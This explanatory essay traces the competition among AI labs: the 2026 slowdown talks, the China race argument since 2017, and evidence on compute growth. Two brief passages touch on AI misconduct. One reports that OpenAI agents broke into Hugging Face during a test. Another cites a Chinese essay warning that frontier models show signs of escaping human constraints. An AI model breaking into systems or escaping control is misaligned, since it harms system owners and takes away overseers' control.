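The laboratories had cooperated in small ways for years. In 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety standards. In 2026 they began to discuss the speed of development. Anthropic, whose model Claude was by then writing 80% of the company's code, argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI, Semafor reported. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the software site Hugging Face during a test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that developers might have to pace their work, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a statement asking the US government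 to help build tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours, with Musk writing "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

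Amodei's most concrete step was to promise outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI would do the same. This could ease the problem in the race model, where each team cuts its precautions because it cannot trust the other to keep its own. The evaluators would help most if they reported on precautions but not on how close each company was to its next advance.

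Some critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the plan was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei wanted to concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI did make some sacrifices. It had slowed work on its model Astra in August over cybersecurity risks, and Altman put off the company's share offering, saying it had too much safety work to do. But OpenAI had released Astra by the autumn, and the companies never published an agreed limit on speed.

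Felstead (2026) had also warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that competition law might forbid a coordinated pause. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and his policy chief disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they alleged an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. Such a case becomes stronger as the companies cooperate more effectively on pace.

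The three leading laboratories also planned a joint standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 wrote in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the proposed body would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The White House had considered creating a regulator as a public-private partnership, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Some people in the industry feared that the body would shut out smaller competitors, particularly those that release their models openly.

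A wider agreement followed on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of these measures limits how fast the companies work.

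### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, The Next Web reported. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

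Anthropic had defended that decision at the time. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead. The defence depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and on whether its own progress makes them hurry. ChatGPT is evidence against the defence on the second point, since OpenAI hurried in response to a chatbot that Anthropic had not released.

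The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the number does not measure how many people thought Anthropic should slow down.

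## When China entered the labs' reasoning, 2016 to 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic defended its speed by saying that competitors would carry on without it. American labs also often argue that if they slowed down, China would reach AGI first. OpenAI's founders did not make that argument when they set up their lab, and Altman had considered and dismissed a version of it before he approached Musk.

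### "Another reason to change course"

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. At 3:34 the next morning Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about it. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and called this maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that afternoon, "100% agreed." He set out a path for OpenAI that began with the existing nonprofit and moved in 2018 to a for-profit company making both AI and hardware. The last stage was a "Government project", beside which he wrote "when: ??". OpenAI blacked out the next few lines when it published the exchange, and they may have explained what he meant.

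This is the first clear mention of China as a threat in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. As the word "another" indicates, China gave Musk one more argument for a change that was already well advanced because of the price of computers and the size of Google. Eight days earlier, Musk had told Brockman that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. On the afternoon before Musk sent the article, Sutskever's regular update listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks, next to negotiating a merger with the chip company Cerebras.

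Besides worrying about losing a race, Musk expected China to take what OpenAI developed. In September 2016 he had already said that a foreign intelligence agency might steal advanced AI. Fear of theft is a reason to keep secrets, hire guards, and perhaps seek a government's protection, but working faster only gives the thief more to steal. Musk did not explain why a for-profit company would be better protected from theft.

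In September 2017, a few days after Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Musk replied on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He described a national race as a danger in itself, so his reply is hard to read as a call to win one.

China then disappears from the published correspondence. When Brockman and Sutskever wrote about an "AGI dictatorship" in September 2017, they named Hassabis and no country. The messages of January 2018 compare OpenAI with Google. The Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI made no exception for a foreign one. Brockman proposed that OpenAI communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, borrowing a Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. He explained it as an unwillingness to destroy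 the world in a close race. Taken literally, the slogan would mean that losing to a communist state is better than an AI disaster, which is the reverse of the geopolitical framing, though he may have been thinking mainly of Google.

The founders wrote at length about money, control and DeepMind over the next year and a half. If China had been among their main motives, it would probably have come up more than once, though they kept sensitive subjects off email and the redactions could hide other mentions of it.

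### Selling AGI to governments

Brockman's "Government project" may have been related to a reported proposal by OpenAI's leaders to raise money by getting the American, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against one another for AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had heard about the proposal from several people. It was made before his time at the company, and he had not seen the memo.

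His account was therefore hearsay, and he had a grievance. OpenAI said it had dismissed him for leaking information. He believed he had become unpopular for warning colleagues that Chinese spies could steal the company's secrets, according to Al-Sibai in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. OpenAI said at the time that it disagreed with how he characterised its work, but it did not address the alleged bidding war.

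In April 2026 The New Yorker published a fuller version, based partly on documents from the period. In this account, Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, suggested in 2017 forming an international body to prevent an arms race. According to Landymore's summary of the magazine's report, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Brockman responded by wondering aloud about playing the powers against one another. Hedley recalled the reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Employees called the idea the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to give OpenAI money, because refusing would be dangerous.

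OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said people had at most "batted around" ideas for encouraging countries to cooperate. The New Yorker reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed resigning, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*.

Clark now works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and Aschenbrenner may have heard the story from the same people who later spoke to the magazine. But Hedley and Clark spoke under their own names, and OpenAI concedes that some discussion took place, so the dispute is over how serious it was.

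If the critics are right, OpenAI's leaders saw China in 2017 as a possible source of money, not as a rival to beat. Nobody who thought Chinese control of AGI would be a catastrophe would have invited China to bid for it. The plan would have relied on countries' fear of one another to make them pay, so OpenAI, which was founded out of fear of Google, would have started a race between states to finance itself.

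### "I've heard things"

The same magazine article contains the earliest report of Altman citing China to ask for money. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he made similar claims in several meetings and promised evidence but never provided it. The officials found no sign of such a project, and one later called the claim "a sales pitch".

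That official is anonymous and was recalling conversations from nine years earlier, and no record of the meetings is public. Altman may have believed a rumour, as he perhaps did in December 2015 when he heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers. Beijing's new plan would have made such a rumour more convincing. But the plan covered manufacturing, farming, policing and much else, and was not a crash programme to build AGI. Altman had also used the phrase "Manhattan Project" himself, in his first email to Musk, to describe the laboratory he wanted to start.

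The timing fits a search for money, since in July 2017 Sutskever had told his colleagues that they would need far more computing power than their donors were paying for. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed national competition to officials and careful international coordination to people worried about safety. The government did not provide the billions, and OpenAI turned to Microsoft.

### Did AlphaGo prompt China's plan?

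DeepMind may have influenced the Chinese plan that caught Musk's attention. An estimated 280 million people in China watched its AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities reportedly told Chinese media not to broadcast that match live.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment", comparing it to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The New York Times reported in 2017 that academics who had advised the Chinese government also thought AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol made a deep impression on politicians. If they were right, DeepMind's success helped start a competition between states, which people at OpenAI then used as an argument.

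The order of events supports a weaker version of this claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | The Pentagon announces what becomes known as the Third Offset strategy |
| March 2015 | Robin Li, head of Baidu, proposes a national "China Brain" project |
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries publish a three-year plan for AI |
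| October 2016 | The White House publishes a strategy for AI research |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan to lead the world by 2030 |

AlphaGo probably made China's existing AI policy larger and more urgent. It cannot have created officials' interest in AI, because they had put AI into national policy eight months before the match against Lee Sedol. The May 2016 plan came out only ten weeks after the match, and officials had probably started drafting it earlier. AlphaGo could more plausibly explain why the 2017 plan was so much more ambitious, but a White House strategy published after the match and before that plan covered much of the same ground. The match makes a better story than a series of ministry documents, and Kai-Fu Lee, who called it China's Sputnik moment, was running an investment fund that benefited from enthusiasm about Chinese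 AI.

Even that would not make competition between laboratories a cause of competition between states. OpenAI was too new in March 2016 to have hurried DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. One company's achievement impressed Chinese officials, who could have drawn the same lesson if OpenAI had never existed.

### The Pentagon's earlier interest

American defence officials had started thinking about AI and China before Altman wrote to Musk. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a programme to preserve the country's military lead as Russia and China modernised their forces. It became known as the Third Offset because the United States had twice used technology to offset an opponent's strength, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision weapons and stealth aircraft. Hagel's list of promising technologies included robotics and autonomous systems. His deputy, Robert Work, later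 put AI at the centre of the strategy.

*Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study of the Chinese military's writings, found that Chinese military strategists followed the Pentagon's plans closely and also saw AlphaGo's victory as a turning point. They therefore had two examples to react to, and the Pentagon's came first.

This is the best evidence for an early geopolitical race, but that race was for better weapons, and the laboratories took little part in it. DeepMind's founders had made Google promise not to use their technology for military purposes. When Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone video through Project Maven, thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. Until about then, the competition between states over military AI was largely independent of the competition between the two laboratories over AGI.

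In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had attended the only meeting of DeepMind's safety board when he was chairman of Google. Robert Work was his deputy, and the other members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. In March 2021, the commissioners concluded that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They recommended that it spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026 and stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips. Several of them worked for companies that stood to gain from such spending, but Work had held much the same view of China since 2014, when he was at the Pentagon.

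On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Officials said China was using such chips to build weapons and to monitor its own people. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead, and that in some technologies it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

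The controls, the most consequential step either government has taken in this competition, took effect seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots had not yet made AGI a subject of everyday politics, and the laboratories' later talk about China cannot have caused the controls. But once Washington had adopted a policy of keeping China behind, a company that wanted something from the government could present its request as part of that policy.

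### How the labs took up the argument

Altman's public position changed over about a year. In June 2023 he told a Beijing conference by video that Chinese researchers should help make AI safe. In July 2024 he wrote in The Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with "no third option". He asked for better security, more data centres and power plants, and rules to help American companies invest abroad.

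People in the industry had been late to think about geopolitics. Patel said in his June 2024 interview with Aschenbrenner that almost nobody he talked to was thinking about the geopolitical implications of AI. Aschenbrenner agreed, saying that people at San Francisco parties talked about AGI as something private laboratories would build. He had just published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, urging the United States and its allies to build AGI before China did.

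The idea of a government crash programme had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before it "hit the mainstream" with that essay, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Critics complained that the commission had offered little evidence that China was doing the same, an objection intelligence officials had raised with Altman seven years earlier.

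Altman also talked to Donald Trump about China. In a 25-minute call shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he told him that the industry would achieve AGI during his term. OpenAI had agreed with Oracle and SoftBank to build $100 billion worth of data centres to get there before Chinese competitors. The Japan Times (2025) reported that announcing the deal would also "outflank Musk", an OpenAI co-founder who was then close to Trump and was suing the company.

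OpenAI used the argument again in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI policy. In its response, the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), and asked for relief from state AI laws and the right to train models on copyrighted work. Google told the White House that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that staying ahead requires giving up oversight.

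Hassabis adopted a milder form of it. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and he and a colleague explained on the company's blog that there was a global competition for leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". He had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

Amodei has been the most consistent on China. In a January 2025 essay, he argued that American companies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail" (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He supports the chip controls, which also suit Anthropic because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Better evidence that his fear of China is sincere came in September 2025, when Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. One of its executives told the Financial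 Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

Altman's own views seem less settled. By August 2025 he had cited the Chinese threat in asking for data centres, lighter regulation and access to copyrighted text. That month he told reporters, "I'm worried about China," and said that it could probably build capacity for running AI models faster than the United States. But Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025) reported that he had little faith in chip export restrictions, the main policy meant to slow China down, and thought the contest had too many layers for anyone to say simply who was ahead.

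### Is China racing to AGI?

The best-known sceptic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which The Wire China published in September 2025, he called the race a powerful but misleading story. He argued that American companies were pursuing superintelligence, while China's strategy prioritised long-term development. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued a few weeks earlier, fits his description because it set targets for how widely industry and public services should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for reaching AGI.

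Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors have also traced who promoted the story of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on their work, found it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China winning "global dominance". Rendall and colleagues agreed in October 2026 that China did not yet appear to be racing. These writers read and cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent investigations would be. Evidence that companies profit from the story also does not show that it is false.

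American developers can still lose their lead to Chinese companies, whether or not Beijing has ordered a race. Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is now his company's main objective, Amadori and colleagues note, and the founder of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has long said the same of his. Both companies are close to the frontier. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, according to figures Abiri cites. In February 2026 Altman called Chinese progress "remarkable" and said that the country's companies were near the frontier in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

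Aschenbrenner's argument is about what the Chinese government could do once it took AGI seriously. He compared China to the United States in 1939, which had a feeble army but enormous factories that it soon turned to making weapons. China can build power stations quickly, and he expected its leaders to "wake up" to AGI just as American officials would. It might not need to catch up through research, because it could steal a finished model. He thought stealing from the laboratories was "extremely easy" and gave the example of Linwei Ding, a Google employee who had copied secret files into a notes application and exported them as PDFs. A jury later convicted Ding of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The Wire China reported that a judge in California has since overturned that verdict. The case shows how poor Google's security was, but it is weak evidence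 of a campaign by the Chinese state.

Training the largest models takes huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, and Patel pointed out to Aschenbrenner that satellites can see both. The lack of any visible Chinese crash programme is therefore stronger evidence that none exists than it would be for a technology that fits in a laboratory. A secret programme is still possible, since the Manhattan Project was secret too.

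The two sides disagree mainly about what China would do next. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to join the race, though he did not claim it already had, and he wanted the United States to build up a lead first. Rendall and colleagues fear that an American dash for AGI would itself bring China into the race. They add that at most one side can win, and that a country about to fall permanently behind might be tempted to go to war.

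Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead over China partly for safety. If it were only three months ahead, he said, it would have to abandon caution. With a longer lead, it could spend six months making its AI safe and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for a settlement.

The race model, in which a leader's best safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, supports him up to a point. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while Chinese enmity stayed at 0.5, its safety level could rise from 0.4 to 0.8. But if its methods, such as chip controls and talk of dominance, also raised Chinese enmity to 1, the level would return to 0.4 and the longer lead would have added no safety. Nobody can measure enmity between countries this precisely, but the calculation shows why a country's methods of pursuing a lead can matter as much as the size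 of the lead.

In a race, each side hurries because of the other. American companies and officials have said openly that they are hurrying because of China. There is little evidence that China's government is hurrying towards AGI because of the United States, although some Chinese companies may well be.

### The talks of 2026

In the summer of 2026, American leaders were still talking about winning. In August Zuckerberg called for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals", and in September Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite both remarks.

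Altman had changed his emphasis again by then. On 12 September, the day he backed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, Fortune reported him as saying that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI. American companies that want to slow down have good reason to want China included. Otherwise, the argument they made to Washington in 2025 applies to their own proposal.

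The two governments did begin to talk about AI. After a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither side gave details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

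The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the problems of global AI governance. Its author warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

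The essay weakens one part of the sceptics' case, the claim that people close to the Chinese leadership think of AI only as a tool for factories and hospitals. It also fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the party would wake up, though the author describes AI as a danger to everyone rather than a prize for the winner. That view could make Beijing more willing to accept limits, but it could also persuade officials that they cannot leave such a technology to the Americans. Altman and Musk were just as alarmed about AI in 2015, and they responded by founding a laboratory to build it.

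## Would the race have happened without the rivalry?

OpenAI's founders first wrote about China as a threat nineteen months after launching the laboratory, so competition between states is a poor explanation for the launch. Three other explanations compete more seriously with distrust. The technical explanation is that results improved so predictably with compute that anyone with enough money would have trained bigger models. The commercial explanation is that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already competing over researchers and products. The ideological explanation is that the founders believed in AGI and wanted to build and control it, and that their talk of fear helped them do so.

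### Did the trend bend when OpenAI appeared?

If OpenAI's arrival sped up the race, training compute should have grown faster after 2015. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) tested for changes in the growth rate using estimates for 123 well-known systems. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months after that. This acceleration came five years before OpenAI was founded and around the time Hassabis and his partners were starting DeepMind, too early for them to have caused it.

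Sevilla and colleagues found another possible change in late 2015, when companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest. OpenAI launched that December, but the first of these models was DeepMind's AlphaGo. The researchers were not confident that the models formed a separate trend. Among models that set a record, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

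Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, later repeated the analysis with three times as much data. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration, but steady growth fitted the data about as well. Growth among the ten largest models at any given time slowed around 2018. The largest models from Google and DeepMind grew about fivefold a year from 2012, and OpenAI's grew at the same rate from 2017.

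The table gives some of the models that used more compute than any before them, from Epoch AI's list of published models.

| Published | Model | Developer | Calculations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Image recognition network | Google | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | DeepMind | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| September 2016 | GNMT (translation) | Google | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar (StarCraft) | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ |
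| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

On these figures, the record grew about sevenfold a year before October 2015 and about fourfold a year afterward, both up to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to Grok 4. OpenAI first held the record in 2020, or in 2019 if its Dota program is dated from its public matches rather than from the paper the company published eight months later.

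The estimates of training compute are rough. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, but the ratio is nearly 500 on Epoch AI's current figures. An error that large could hide a small bend in the trend, though probably not a dramatic one.

A steady trend also does not prove that rivalry had no effect. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth was easy at first because researchers had been using only a fraction of the hardware available. Beyond about 10²² calculations, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at about 49% a year since 2023, while the compute behind the largest language models has grown fivefold a year. Most of that growth therefore comes from decisions to spend more money.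 Without a competitor, Google might have spent less, and growth might have slowed further. The data suggest that OpenAI did not cause a large acceleration, but rivalry may still have prevented a slowdown.

### Would anyone with money have scaled?

The technical explanation is most persuasive about who made the discoveries. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. Epoch AI estimates that they trained it with about 1/900 of the compute used to train GNMT, the translation system Google had published nine months earlier. Many laboratories could have afforded the experiment, and all of them could use the design once Google published it.

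Six months later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that scaling was predictable, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language, images and speech on increasingly large datasets, using about 50 years' worth of GPU time. Errors fell along a power law, meaning they were proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative power. This power was usually between −0.07 and −0.35, so doubling the data usually cut errors by between 5% and 22%. A better model design reduced errors at every data size but didn't make them fall faster as data increased. The team recommended scaling because it was less risky than waiting for a good idea, and their stated aim was better products.

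OpenAI's researchers extended this to model size and compute in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a transformer's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. If a developer divides its compute well between model size and training, the loss *L* depends on the compute *C* as

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held as the scale increased more than ten-million-fold. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) credited both Baidu and OpenAI with quantifying the idea that bigger is better.

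Google was also building larger language models in these years. BERT, published four months after GPT-1, used about 16 times as much compute as GPT-1, and T5, published eight months after GPT-2, used about 17 times as much as GPT-2. In January 2020 Google Brain published Meena, a chatbot trained with a third of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 four months later. OpenAI's papers may have encouraged some of this work, but Google clearly had the skill and hardware to build large models.

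The weakness in the argument that the race would have happened anyway is that companies were slow to act on what they knew about scaling. Baidu's researchers had described predictable scaling in 2017, yet the largest Baidu language model that Epoch AI lists for 2020 used less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. For more than fourteen months, no other company on the list matched GPT-3's compute. Then AI21 Labs, Google, Microsoft with Nvidia, Inspur, DeepMind and Baidu all passed it between August and December 2021. They followed so quickly that a lack of money or engineers can't explain the earlier delay.

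DeepMind may have lacked a reason to take the risk of building GPT-3. A former DeepMind researcher argues in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that the laboratory clearly had the resources. But GPT-3 had no defined target, unlike AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and an organisation that valued papers in leading journals had little reason to fund what looked like mere engineering. OpenAI cared more about building working systems, and in 2019 it "had something to prove". The scaling laws could not show whether the risk was worth taking, because they predicted how far a model's loss would fall but not what the model would then be able to do.

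Even people with an interest in OpenAI's success had doubts. Metz and colleagues describe a dinner in 2022 at which Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Altman and Brockman he doubted that large language models could work. He said he would stay sceptical until one could pass an advanced school biology exam. They came back on 24 August with GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Gates's doubts two years after GPT-3 make it hard to argue that anyone with money would have recognised the promise of large language models by 2020.

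GPT-3 gave others the proof they needed to justify spending more on compute. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay written after its release, describes safety researchers' worry that this would start an arms race. It also raises the possibility that the money would otherwise have gone to more dangerous approaches.

Google's next large chatbot after Meena was LaMDA, which Epoch AI dates to February 2022 and which used slightly more compute than GPT-3. If Google would have built LaMDA on the same schedule without OpenAI, then OpenAI brought language models of that size forward by less than two years. If GPT-3 led Google to build LaMDA sooner, the figure is larger. The technical explanation is therefore good evidence that such models would have been built anyway, but much weaker evidence of when.

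### The business of AI

Companies wanted better products before either laboratory existed. In 2008, chance meetings with academics led Microsoft and Google to try neural networks, and both soon had much better speech or image recognition, according to the digital library service Hoopla's description of Metz's book *Genius Makers*. The Hinton auction then showed what such companies would pay for researchers. Facebook is the best test of the commercial explanation, because Zuckerberg had no known fear of Google's AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind Facebook's largest models grew about sevenfold a year from 2015. That is at least as fast as the growth at OpenAI or DeepMind, although the margins of error overlap.

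Commerce also best explains the pace after 2022. Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026) reports that Hassabis, describing a threat to Google's business, said OpenAI and Microsoft had driven their tanks onto Google's lawn and that it was now wartime. He has also admitted that he had not planned to develop AI in such fierce commercial competition. The same article reports that Microsoft and three other technology companies planned to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Personal rivalry between founders could not raise that much money unless investors also expected a profit.

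But the companies were competing to sell advertising, cloud computing and translation, which did not require AGI or even a public chatbot. Google had LaMDA in 2022 but kept it internal, partly because a bad answer could damage a profitable business. OpenAI had little to lose and so was more likely to release a chatbot first, but its founders had not set it up to sell anything. Ordinary competition would probably have led to heavy spending on AI anyway, but it is less likely to have produced two laboratories that had both declared AGI as their goal by 2015.

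### Belief, ambition and control

Distrust of a rival cannot explain the first AGI laboratory, because it had no rivals. When Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg started DeepMind in 2010, few people were working on AGI. The founders already feared the technology, and they responded by setting out to build it. They were connected to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders sincerely believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to protect the world.

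Some of the people involved also had motives to move fast that did not depend on a rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once asked Hinton, who fears that people will use AI as a weapon against the public, why he kept building it. Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "simply too sweet", according to The Wire. He also called Hassabis the most competitive person he had ever met, according to a review of Mallaby's history.

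Amodei's example shows how easily fear of a technology can combine with the ambition to be the one who builds it. VandeHei writes that Amodei used to give new employees at Anthropic a history of the atomic bomb and has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues to keep it secret, drafted the letter that led to the Manhattan Project, and then tried to stop the bomb's use.

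OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and by the end of 2022 they had one that was publicly ahead of Google. If fear of a Google monopoly had been their only motive, OpenAI could then have slowed down. Instead, it released GPT-4 less than four months later, which points to ambition. This evidence is not decisive, because OpenAI's leaders could reply that Google was still far richer and that Anthropic was now competing with them. Musk's insistence in 2017 on controlling OpenAI also points to ambition, since the company was supposed to prevent one person from controlling AGI.

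The claim that fear was only a cover goes too far. Musk wrote about his dread of DeepMind in private, including to people he had no need to persuade. Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their main source of money by objecting to his control. The distrust also depended on belief in AGI, because people would fear a rival using it to become dictator only if they thought it could be built. This may be why the same facts about Google alarmed Musk and left Zuckerberg calm. Belief and ambition can explain why these people wanted to build AGI, but not why OpenAI's founders refused to leave it to DeepMind, which distrust still explains best.

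### What the historians conclude

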